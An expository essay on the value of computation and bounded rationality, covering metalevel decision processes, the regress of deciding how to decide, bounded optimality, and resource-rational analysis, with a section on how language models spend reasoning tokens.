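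To meet Good's standard, an agent has to judge what a piece of thinking is worth before doing it. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined this worth, the value of computation, as the expected gain in decision quality from a further piece of thinking, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses. It resembles the value of information, except that the agent may already have all the relevant facts. The tenant already has her timetables, but until she works out whether the tram from flat B meets the bus to her office, she can treat yes and no as equally likely and value working it out as she would value a phone call.

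### Beliefs as states, computations as moves

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, write this down as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. The agent is in some state and picks an action, which brings a reward or a cost and leads to a new state. The probabilities of the new states depend only on the current state and the action. In a metalevel decision process, the states are the agent's possible beliefs $b$, and the actions are the computations $c$ open to her, plus stopping. A computation costs something and changes her beliefs. Stopping earns her $U(b)$, the expected utility of whichever option looks best at that point. If $b'$ stands for her beliefs after a computation, the most she can expect from $b$ onwards is

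$$V(b)=\max\Big\{U(b),\ \max_c\big(\mathbb{E}[V(b')\mid b,c]-\text{cost}(c)\big)\Big\}$$

and the value of a computation is

$$VOC(c,b)=\mathbb{E}[V(b')\mid b,c]-\text{cost}(c)-U(b)$$

She should carry out the computation with the highest value and stop once none has a positive value.

Suppose flat A is certain to be worth 0.6 to the tenant, while flat B is worth 0.8 if the tram meets the bus and 0.2 if it doesn't, with equal chances. If she decides now, she takes A, because B's expected utility is only 0.5. If she checks the timetables first, there is a half chance that she finds B is worth 0.8 and takes it, and a half chance that she takes A. Her expected utility is then 0.7, a gain of 0.1. If checking lowers her utility by 0.02, it has a net value of 0.08 and she should do it. If A were worth 0.85, checking would have a net value of −0.02, because she would choose A whatever she learned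 about B.

Now suppose that B is worth 0.9 if two connections both work, and 0 otherwise. Each works with a chance of one half, independently of the other, and checking either costs 0.02. B's expected utility is 0.225. If she checks one connection and finds that it works, B rises to 0.45, which is still below A's 0.6. So one check by itself can't change her choice and gains nothing. The values of her possible belief states, worked out from the last check backwards, show why she should make it anyway:

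| What she knows about flat B | Value of stopping | Value of making another check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.645 |
| One connection works | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| One connection fails | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Both connections work | 0.90 | nothing left to check |

In one case in four she ends up with a flat worth 0.9 instead of 0.6, an average gain of 0.075. She always makes one check but makes the other only half the time, so the expected cost is 0.03 and the net gain is 0.045.

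A rule that looks one step ahead misses this gain. It values each computation as if it were the last:

$$VOC_1(c,b)=\mathbb{E}[U(b')\mid b,c]-\text{cost}(c)-U(b)$$

For the tenant's first check this comes to −0.02, so she would stop and sign for flat A. The one-step rule is optimal when each further computation improves the decision by less than the one before. This is true of the search for a flat in a known market, where weighing one more viewing against its cost gave the best threshold. The rule fails when thinking improves the decision only after several steps. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an official deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One reassuring simulation may not be enough to justify staying, but two or three might be.

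Whether to start a line of thought therefore depends on whether there will be time to finish it. If the tenant has time for only one check, the one-step rule is right and she shouldn't start. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, describes a chess player short of time who ignores a complicated move because she could not think it through. He defines the value of a computation for two extreme cases, when no further thinking will follow it and when an unlimited amount will.

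### Approximations that work in tests

Working backwards is easy with four belief states, but twenty connections, each unchecked, working or failing, give $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts that still take more than one step into account. In 2012, Nicholas Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" rule, which evaluates any number of computations about one option at a time while holding the value of the best alternative fixed. This is enough for the tenant's two connections, since both concern flat B.

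Callaway and colleagues start from two quantities that are easier to calculate. If more thinking never makes the decision worse on average, the gain from computing well, before costs, is at least the gain from a single step and at most the gain from perfect information. For the tenant those limits are 0 and 0.075. Their program estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mix of such quantities, minus a weighted cost, and finds the weights by trial and error on thousands of simulated decisions. They tested it on choices among two to five options of unknown quality and on planning a path through a branching tree, over a range of thinking costs. The scores are average rewards after paying for the thinking, and those for planning are per step:

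| Rule for thinking | Choosing an option | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mix | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One step ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Think as long as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The optimal policy scored 0.660 on choosing an option. For the larger trees, computing it would have taken more than six hours. The one-step rule lost some performance in both tests, but far less than thinking without regard to the resources it used.

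These scores leave out the effort of choosing what to think about, which Callaway and colleagues counted in a simulated tornado emergency. An official had 24 hours and one supercomputer to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate, and each weather simulation took between fifteen minutes and sixteen hours. The method took a few milliseconds to pick the next simulation, and it led to better decisions than spreading the simulations evenly. The example suits the method because running a simulation takes far longer than choosing one. The example also doesn't count the time spent learning the weights.

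*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) tested a one-step rule on a harder problem, in which the world may change while the agent thinks. The agent had to cross a windy grid of 10,000 squares, and its planner kept an upper limit on the cost of each route. The rule predicted how much another round of planning would lower those limits. When the agent stayed put while it planned, the rule beat every fixed schedule of thinking and acting, even the best-tuned. When the wind blew the agent away from its goal during planning, the rule gained little. The agent sometimes drifted onto an unfamiliar square, stopped to think, and drifted further. In that case, planning briefly at the start and then not at all was close to optimal. Looking several steps ahead did not help, because the prediction errors accumulated.

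### Why choosing what to think about is hard

An agent could avoid such approximations if it had a fast way to find the best course of thought. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that three versions of this task are NP-hard. No one knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would give fast methods for many other problems, including the travelling salesman's problem.

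One task is to divide a fixed amount of computing time among several problems. Suppose a newspaper has until five in the morning to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows how much each hour of computing would save in each. With five hours, the best plan is to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, the best plan drops both of those cities and spends all six hours on the third, which saves 4. The task is difficult because many algorithms have a setup phase that yields nothing, like the tenant's first check. If returns diminished from the start in every city, the newspaper could simply give each hour to the city where it would help most.

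Another problem is deciding which options to examine before picking one. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at one of three sites, but has time for only some of the tests that would show what is there. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best first test is NP-hard even if no option needs more than one test and every result is worth −1, 0 or 1.

The last is to choose questions that identify the situation one is in. Suppose a robot stands before a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and acting on a wrong guess would destroy the robot. If it can ask only one question, it should ask whether it is inside a building, because a yes would prove that the gap is a staircase. If it can ask two, it should first drop something and listen for the impact, although that answer alone can never identify the gap. Choosing such questions is NP-hard even when the situation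 fully determines every answer. When answers are partly random, it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

Lin's theoretical result, which sounds like the opposite, concerns an agent who faces an ordinary Markov decision problem and has a program for solving it. At each moment she either runs the program for one more step or acts on its current recommendation. Lin proved that finding the best policy for switching between the two is at most polynomially harder than running the program to the end. To prove this, Lin runs the program on the problem, records every internal state it passes through, pairs each with every state of the world, and solves the resulting larger decision problem by standard methods.

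The results are compatible because the agents have different choices. Lin's agent decides only whether to continue, so its possible states of mind form a single sequence, with one for each step of the program. Conitzer and Sandholm's agents decide what to compute, so the combinations of things they might have computed multiply, like the tenant's 3.5 billion belief states. Lin's result is also relative to the program's running time, so if the program takes exponentially long to solve the original problem, planning when to stop it may take that long too.

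The theorem also doesn't help an agent that is short of time. Its proof solves the original problem completely to find out whether solving it was worthwhile, and it assumes that the agent knows in advance what each step of the program will do. Lin concludes that optimal metareasoning is impractical, and that having to ration the time spent on it starts a regress. Sezener thinks that an agent with a good ordinary planner would often do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none. Conitzer and Sandholm do not take their results as an argument against metareasoning. Hardness proofs concern the worst cases and do not rule out methods that are usually fast or nearly optimal.

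### How language models spend their reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which makes the amount of thinking visible. Users pay for this reasoning by the token (a word or piece of a word), so thinking has a price. On average, models reason longer on harder problems. In *GIM (2026)*, a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, the number of tokens used per question rose roughly exponentially with difficulty.

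An average like this can hide poor decisions about when to stop. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with open reasoning models on puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. The models' failed attempts were about twice as long as their successful ones. Among people attempting the same puzzle, those who succeeded had spent about a quarter more time than those who failed, which fits the idea that some people give up early when they see no way forward. Each model tried each puzzle only once, and a weaker model may both reason longer and fail more often, so the data do not show that any one model would have done better by stopping earlier.

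Experiments that control the length of reasoning provide more direct evidence. *When More Thinking Hurts (2026)* found that the best budget on a set of 500 mathematics problems ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest. When the researchers forced one model to continue reasoning, its accuracy fell from 53.8 per cent at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 48.2 per cent at 12,000–16,000. It fell by a similar amount when the model continued without being forced. On a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question (2026)* found that a small model did better with a cap of 1,500 tokens than with either unlimited reasoning or none.

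Models can also think too little about a promising idea while writing too much overall. *The Deterministic Horizon (2026)* cites a 2025 study in which models used 225 per cent more tokens and switched between lines of thought 418 per cent more often when their answers were wrong than when they were right. Training can teach a model when and how much to reason. On the hardest mathematics problems, the model trained in *When2Think (2026)* used 2,276 fewer tokens than the model it was compared with, at the same accuracy. On deliberately altered word problems, it used more tokens and gained 6.3 percentage points in accuracy.

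To call reasoning excessive, we need a measure of how much was needed. *Thinking Past the Answer (2026)* defines a problem's difficulty for a given model as the shortest stretch of reasoning after which the model can answer correctly. Any further reasoning counts as surplus, but only in hindsight. A model that has reached the right answer without being sure of it may have good reason to check, just as the tenant's check was worth making even when she ended up with flat A.

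Commercial models let users set the level of effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied this setting for eight recent models on mathematics, science questions, software repairs and tasks in a computer terminal. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For software tasks solved at every level, GPT-5.6-sol cost an average of 0.27 dollars at low effort and 1.24 dollars at its highest setting, where it made about twice as many calls. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

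Models usually solved more tasks with more effort. But when GPT-5.6-sol went from its second-highest effort setting to its highest on the terminal tasks, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. Those eight failures may be luck, since such reversals were about as common in repeated runs as chance would produce. The evidence that models use more effort than they need is stronger than the evidence that extra effort hurts their performance.

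Sun and colleagues also let the models choose their own level from the task description, but this did not consistently beat choosing at random. Starting at the lowest level and moving to the highest only after a failed check worked better. Compared with a fixed high setting, it raised GPT-5.6-sol's success on the terminal tasks from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent and cut its cost by 17.4 per cent. Part of that gain must come from having a second attempt and a reliable test of the first, which a user often lacks. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) reports a similar advantage in a simulator of code edits, where a policy that began with the smallest plausible plan and widened it after failures cost 85 per cent less than reading every file first. On the hardest edits, though, a policy that traced the connections between files from the start cost less.

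A model may keep searching even when it can tell that further searching is useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight actions in which to search and answer a question, with a search tool that sometimes returned text about unrelated subjects. When the tool had failed, the agents judged its results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

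Telling the agents about costs was of limited help. When told their budget, the smaller models waited until their last action to answer, and doubling the budget made them wait twice as long without answering more questions correctly. A stated price of 0.05 per search, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, did not change this. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question once it knew the price, but the number of useless results it had seen did not affect when it stopped. *Calibrate-Then-Act (2026)* reports that even a small model can follow the optimal policy in a textbook search problem with stated odds and costs, so small models are capable of the reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, only a fixed rule imposed from outside worked for every agent. It allowed no more searches after five useless results in a row, and it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from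 50 to 60 per cent across tools that always failed, failed for a while or never failed.

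## Choosing a way of choosing

Zhang and colleagues set the rule that stopped their agents after five useless searches. An agent without such help has to decide for itself how to search and when to stop, and that takes thought too. Savage raised this difficulty in 1967, in a remark quoted at the start of Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). He asked whether decision theory could allow for the resources that thinking uses, "or would that entail paradox?"

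The paradox he had in mind is probably a regress, which the philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes as a ladder of decision problems. At the bottom, the tenant has to choose a flat. Comparing flats takes effort, so one level up she has to choose a method, such as counting good features or spending a weekend on timetables. Comparing methods takes effort as well, so above that she has to choose a way of choosing methods. The argument runs as follows:

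1. When thinking is costly, a rational agent uses the method of deciding that gives the best results after subtracting its costs.
2. Finding that method is itself a decision problem.
3. Solving this problem also costs something.
4. So a rational agent must find the best method of solving it, which is a further problem of the same kind.

Step 4 repeats the requirement in step 1 one level higher, and nothing in the argument ends the repetition. An agent who had to complete every level before acting would never act. If she stops at some level, she seems to rely on a method she has not justified.

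The difficulty is greatest for unfamiliar problems. A tenant who has rented five flats can reuse whatever worked before. If she has to choose a surgeon for the first time, she must work out how to compare surgeons, and she probably has no practised way of working that out either.

People do stop, and the philosopher Hanti Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, says the problem is to explain what makes it rational to stop. Thorstad accepts that higher levels quickly take more time and effort and bring less benefit. But an agent who uses this fact to decide where to stop has made one more judgement about whether the effort is worthwhile, and the argument applies to that judgement too.

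### A model with every level in it

Lipman responds by describing the agent's problem in a way that already includes all the levels. In his example, an agent can accept 100 dollars for certain or take a gamble that pays 200 dollars if a 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so he has all the facts, but he has not worked out what they imply. Lipman therefore treats "prime" and "not prime" as two possible states of the world, although one of them is mathematically impossible.

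Suppose the agent thinks the two are equally likely, so either choice is worth 100 dollars on average. If he tested the number first, he would get 200 dollars half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 150. But the test is equally likely to take 10 or 90 dollars' worth of effort, and he doesn't know which, so testing nets 100 dollars on average, no better than guessing. Now suppose he can pay 5 dollars to find out how much effort the test will take. He will test if it takes 10 dollars' worth and guess otherwise, so he can expect 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 115 dollars. A model that included the test but no way to learn how much effort it takes would leave out his best option.

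Let $D_0$ be the agent's basic actions, and let $F(D)$ be the options in $D$ together with every procedure for reducing his uncertainty about them. Each level adds to the one before:

$$D_1=F(D_0),\quad D_2=F(D_1),\quad D_3=F(D_2),\ \dots$$

Lipman looks for a fixed point, a set of options $D$ such that $D=F(D)$. This set already includes every way the agent could improve his decision.

Pooling the options from levels 1, 2, 3 and so on does not generally produce a fixed point. A procedure that uses a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end is not in any of those levels, because it draws on all of them. Lipman proved that the sequence of levels reaches a fixed point if it continues far enough into the transfinite ordinals, which number the positions after all the whole numbers. He had to assume a limit, possibly an infinite one, on how many aspects of the agent's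 uncertainty a single computation can reveal. Without such a limit, the possible computations would always outnumber the states that are supposed to describe them.

The theorist, not the agent, works through this sequence to establish that a complete description exists. Lipman argues that, given that description, the agent takes the option that looks best to him, since nothing could explain why someone who sees one option as best would choose another.

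Lipman acknowledges that the proof doesn't show how to construct the complete description, and that it takes the agent's view of his options as given, however mistaken. The proof answers Savage's question, because a theorist can treat a limited agent as an optimiser without contradiction. But the tenant can't use it to decide when to stop. Thorstad adds that the higher the hierarchy goes, the less it resembles a problem that a limited agent could face.

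Trammell (2021) offers a similar solution for a person who is unsure which standard to rank her options by, unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. If she can put numbers on how choiceworthy each act is, and certain other conditions hold, her rankings converge as the levels rise. Weaker conditions are enough if the levels continue into the transfinite. Other theorists have tried to show that above some level, all further deliberation leads to the same act. Thorstad reports that in Philippe Mongin's 2000 version, a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation produces the same act in every state of the world. Such deliberation ignores evidence, so it is usually irrational.

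### Methods that nobody chose

In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster proposed that an agent should decide at some level to stop deliberating and satisfice. Thorstad does not see how this helps. A satisficer needs an aspiration level, a rule for lowering it, and an order in which to look at options, and she could deliberate about each of these. Elster is right that she has to stop somewhere, but the argument was supposed to establish that.

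A more promising reply rejects step 4. The tenant can be rational in using the best available method even if she did not choose it by the best method of choosing methods. Perhaps she counts good features because her mother did. If counting gives the best results, allowing for the time and effort it takes, it is the right method for her even though she never compared it with another.

Thorstad defends a version of this reply. He holds that how to act, how to deliberate and how to manage one's deliberation are separate problems, each with its own best answer, and that nobody has to solve them all at once. People may face only the first few of these problems, because they cannot deliberate at higher levels. Even someone capable of twelfth-order deliberation would do best not to engage in it. People also don't need a theory of their own thinking to manage it. According to a view of the mind that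 Thorstad considers increasingly popular, they manage it largely by attending to feelings that arise as they think, such as a sense that an answer came too easily.

This removes the threat that no act could ever be rational. It doesn't show whether the method the tenant got from her mother is good. If she begins to doubt that method, she can examine it, but she will have to use another method to do so.

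### When a good method picks the worse option

Thorstad's other paradox concerns the choices that good methods produce. Suppose a traveller needs a hotel room for a conference. She decides to take the first one she finds that costs under 150 dollars, is within five miles, and has at least three stars and breakfast. She passes over an excellent room at 100 dollars because it is six miles away, and takes a barely adequate one at the top of her price range.

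Say the room she rejected is worth 90 to her and the room she booked is worth 70. A thorough comparison would have identified the better room but taken an evening she values at 30. Her quick search took time she values at 2. She nets 68 from the quick search and would have netted 60 from the thorough one, so her method was better, even though she booked a worse room than one she had already seen. The economist Frank Knight concluded from such cases in 1921 that sometimes "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Taken literally, that is a contradiction, and Thorstad compares three ways of avoiding it.

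One approach is to weaken the standard for acts, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. Thorstad's main example is Slote's work on satisficing. The traveller's booking meets this standard because the room is adequate. But if a colleague pointed out the other room, and she could switch with one click and no fee, she would surely switch. She would not insist that her original booking had been just as rational. A standard that counts both bookings as fully rational cannot explain why she should change.

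Simon's definition of procedural rationality suggests judging the act by the process behind it. The booking is then rational because a sensible method led to it. Thorstad objects that this makes every result of a good process rational, including the errors it lets through. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs ten cents, though the right answer is five. They could avoid such mistakes by checking every quick answer, but they would waste a lot of time on answers that were already right, so a sensible policy on checking will miss some errors. If whatever results from a sensible policy is rational, then the answer "ten cents" is rational, and so is the careless reasoning that led to it. A defender of Simon could judge the answer only by the reasoning that directly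 produced it, but would then have to explain why that process counts and the policy on checking does not.

Thorstad's own proposal, level separation, is to judge an act and the method used to choose it separately, comparing each with its own alternatives. Booking the room was irrational because 70 is less than 90, but searching as she did was rational because 68 is more than 60. On this view, people who call the booking rational are mistaking the rationality of her method for the rationality of the booking.

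Level separation fits the traveller's reaction best, but it implies that someone who manages her thinking perfectly will still act irrationally quite often. The dispute with Simon is also partly about the word "rational", since both sides can accept all four numbers. The question matters more when people assign blame. Thorstad describes a mother, busy with work and urgent bills, who takes out a loan she cannot repay, so that her family loses its home. She divided her attention as well as she could. He argues that because her family can blame her for taking the loan, taking it was irrational. Whether they can blame her is doubtful, because people often excuse a mistake when someone has divided her attention as well as she could. He argues more convincingly that anyone who thinks people should bear the consequences of their own irrational choices has to say whether they mean the loan or the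 way she came to take it, because the answer determines whether they think she is owed a home.

### Choosing a program instead of an act

Engineers who build a machine can choose its method of deciding before it has any decisions to make. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, base their standard of rationality on this choice. Let $M$ be a machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run. Let $\mathbf{E}$ be the environments it may have to work in, with a probability $p(E)$ for each, and let $U$ measure how well events turn out by the designer's lights. The value of a program $l$ is the expected utility of whatever happens when the machine runs it:

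$$V(l,M,\mathbf{E})=\sum_{E\in\mathbf{E}}p(E)\,U(\text{what happens when } M \text{ runs } l \text{ in } E)$$

A program $l^*$ is bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine has a higher value:

$$V(l^*,M,\mathbf{E})\;\ge\;V(l,M,\mathbf{E})\quad\text{for every } l \text{ in } \mathcal{L}_M$$

A perfectly rational agent would instead choose the best of all conceivable ways of responding to events, including those no program could compute in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the best move but lose on the clock. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Most don't play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules, which makes it bounded optimal.

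Russell and Subramanian's definition also improves on Good's type II rationality. Good's standard requires the best deliberation for each decision, and finding that deliberation may take longer than making the decision. Under Russell and Subramanian's definition, time spent choosing what to think about lowers a program's value like any other delay.

Their main example is a machine that reads postcodes and sends letters to the right bins. It has several neural networks to choose from, and slower networks are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine must act on the best answer it has. Suppose one network takes 2 seconds and is right 60 per cent of the time, and another takes 6 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a letter the machine has not read by then counts as a failure.

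| Program | Chance of sorting the letter correctly |
|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Slow network only | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Fast network, then slow | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54 |

Running both is best because the fast answer is available while the slow network works. Russell and Subramanian proved that if the arrival time of the next letter is known exactly, the machine should run only the most accurate network that can finish in time. They also proved that a single network is best when each second taken reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount. In their simulation, with forty networks and random arrivals, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network at the most productive speed, about six letters a minute. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable.

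For anything more complicated than a mail sorter, strict bounded optimality is hard to prove, and a slightly different machine may need a different program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser property. Let $V^*(l,M,n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in environments of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be a machine $k$ times as fast. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n>n_0$,

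$$V^*(l,kM,n)\;\ge\;V^*(l',M,n)$$

In other words, a machine that was faster by some fixed factor would let the program match any rival on all sufficiently complex problems.

This looser standard lets one program serve every deadline. The program runs the best method for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose the real deadline is $t$ seconds. The first method in the series designed for at least that long takes less than $2t$ seconds, and all the methods up to and including it take less than $4t$. On a machine four times as fast, they finish before the deadline, so the program needs at most four times the speed to do as well as one designed for that deadline. If there is no deadline but an answer is worth less the later it comes, the program also needs a test for when an answer is good enough. Russell and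 Subramanian use an aspiration level, as Simon did, but have the designer work it out.

Bounded optimality ends the regress for the agent because the agent does not choose its program. The program may include steps for choosing between methods, and even for choosing how to choose, but only as many as improve its results on the machine it runs on. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many different programs, so at least one of them is best.

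The designer does have to choose, but this is manageable for the mail sorter. Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of networks, multiplied by their total running time. They also report a proof by John Binder that finding the best sequence can be exponentially hard if the designer can learn about the deadline only by asking for its probability at one time after another. For chess, they write that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best program for an eight-megabyte computer.

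The designer has to decide how long to keep looking for a better program, much as the tenant has to decide how long to compare methods. The decision matters less if she searches only once for a program that will sort millions of letters. Her program can also be close to the best even if she makes some mistakes. Russell and Subramanian proved that if each network is within $\epsilon$ of the best one of its speed, and her estimates of accuracy are within $\epsilon_q$, the program's value falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $\epsilon_q$ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. But to be sure that she was making the best use of her own time, she would have to be bounded optimal herself, and she has no guarantee of that because she did not design her own mind.

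### Charging for computation or limiting it

Bounded optimality takes the machine's limits as fixed. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) distinguish two traditions in game theory. In Ariel Rubinstein's, complex computation reduces a player's payoff, while Abraham Neyman's limits how much computation players can do but leaves their payoffs unchanged within that limit. Whether players cooperate can depend on which approach is used.

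In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both players are fully rational and know they will play 100 rounds, they defect in every round. Neither has any reason to cooperate in round 100, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

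Now let each player be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's move determines its next state. The grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, needs only two states. Two grim triggers earn 300 each. The only way to do better against a grim trigger is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 302 but requires a hundred states to count the rounds. If no machine can have more than fifty states, neither player can gain by switching machines, so cooperation is stable. Neyman proved a far more general theorem. As Russell and Subramanian describe it, a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists as long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, so the machines may have many more states than they need for counting.

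Suppose instead that players can have as many states as they like, but each state reduces their payoff by 0.1. Defecting in the last round gains 2 but takes 98 extra states, which reduce the payoff by 9.8, so the deduction also deters players from counting rounds. But it undermines the threat that sustained cooperation. Against a grim trigger, a one-state machine that always cooperates earns the same 300 and loses 0.1 less to the deduction. If one player switches to that machine, the other can defect in every round and earn 500. The pair of grim triggers is therefore unstable for any deduction above zero. With a deduction, a state for punishing defectors is worth having only if the machine uses it during play, whereas under a limit a player can keep a spare one without loss.

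Halpern and colleagues apply charges to decisions by a single agent. Suppose someone has to say whether a number is prime, winning 1,000 dollars if right, losing 1,000 if wrong, and getting 1 dollar for passing. She chooses a program, and its running time counts against her. If she could choose after learning the answer, the best program would just print it. To avoid this triviality, the model includes her uncertainty about what each program will output and how long it will take. Like Lipman's model, it therefore allows states that are mathematically impossible. If $O$ is the output of program $m$ and $C$ is its complexity, given a state $s$ and an input $t$, she chooses the program that maximises

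$$\sum_{s,t}P(s,t)\;u\big(s,\,t,\,O(m,s,t),\,C(m,s,t)\big)$$

This approach gives value to information that is worthless under the standard calculation. Suppose a secret number between 1 and 1,000 is in a safe with a combination of forty binary digits. Learning the first twenty digits of the combination doesn't change anyone's probabilities for the secret. But it reduces the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million, which is valuable if each attempt takes time or money.

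Models that weigh the effort of computation against the benefit of a better decision can also explain some apparent biases. Suppose a person reads reports on whether a defendant is guilty, and each takes a little effort to read. After enough reports on one side, the next is too unlikely to change her mind to be worth the effort, so she ignores the rest. Two people who start with slightly different opinions can then read the same series and reach opposite conclusions, because one is convinced by the early reports and stops, while the other keeps reading and finds stronger evidence on the other side. In other models, agents with limited memory behave similarly.

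A penalty for using a resource makes most sense when the resource has other uses, as time does. A limit makes more sense for a capacity that a person cannot save for later or get more of, such as working memory. Psychologists who apply bounded optimality to people have used both.

### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat the human brain as the machine and ask which way of thinking makes the best use of it. The brain can carry out only a limited set $H$ of mental strategies, and each uses time and attention that a person could spend on something else. For a given situation, the best strategy is

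$$h^*=\operatorname*{argmax}_{h\in H}\big\{\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of }h)]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of }h]\big\}$$

People do not have to solve this equation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved it, at least roughly, for most everyday decisions, so people can use a simple rule without having to discover it on the spot. This view answers the regress by rejecting step 4, and it offers an explanation of where the unchosen methods come from. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people sometimes have to choose between strategies, and that they may use further rules of thumb to do so.

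A resource-rational analysis has five steps, which the resource-rational explanation of anchoring illustrates. Anchoring is the tendency for a numerical estimate to stay too close to its starting value. Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1974, and many psychologists have taken it as a sign that people think too little.

1. State the problem the mind is solving. Here, a person has to estimate an unknown number from what she knows.
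2. Suppose a set of mental operations and their costs. In the model of Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, she considers small changes to her current estimate one after another. She is more likely to accept a change if the new value is plausible and the old one isn't, a rule that *Pause before action* also uses to simulate judgements about black-and-white grids. Each change she considers takes time.
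3. Find the best strategy that uses only these operations. For anchoring, this means finding how many changes she should consider before she stops.
4. Compare the predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions if the predictions are wrong, then repeat the process or stop.

A simplified version of step 3 shows why stopping early can be best. Suppose a person's starting value is 40 too low and each adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining error. She loses one point for each unit of error in her final estimate and two points for each adjustment. She should continue as long as the next adjustment would remove more than two units of error, so she makes six adjustments and stops about 7 too low. If she loses four points for each adjustment instead, she makes four and stops about 13 too low. Both estimates are biased towards the anchor, but each keeps her total loss as low as possible.

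The model therefore predicts that people will adjust less when the penalty for taking time is high and more when the penalty for error is high. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*, confirmed both predictions in two experiments that varied these penalties. Other evidence is mixed. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites earlier work in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted less, which fits the idea that adjusting takes effort, but found that waking people in the night did not strengthen the anchoring effect. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies of the standard anchoring task that found no sign of adjustment. If people do not adjust in that task, a theory of the best number of adjustments cannot explain their errors there, though it may still explain behaviour in other tasks.

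The same approach offers another explanation of the guessing experiments that Simon described, in which people predict the common symbol only about as often as it comes up. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Edward Vul and colleagues on agents who decide by running mental simulations. An agent who imagines the next symbol once and predicts that symbol will behave the same way, and in Simon's example she will be right 58 per cent of the time. If she imagines it three times and goes with the majority, she will be right about 61 per cent of the time, a small gain for three times as many simulations. Vul's group calculated that a single simulation is best when acting takes no more than three times as long as simulating. Higher stakes justify more simulations, and in experiments people move towards always naming the common symbol as the payments rise.

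Lieder and Griffiths find that people are only partly resource-rational. In one set of planning tasks, people's trade-off between decision quality and time was about 86 per cent as good as the best possible, and they made the same choice as the optimal strategy about 55 per cent of the time. In simple perceptual judgements, people gathered more information than they should have.

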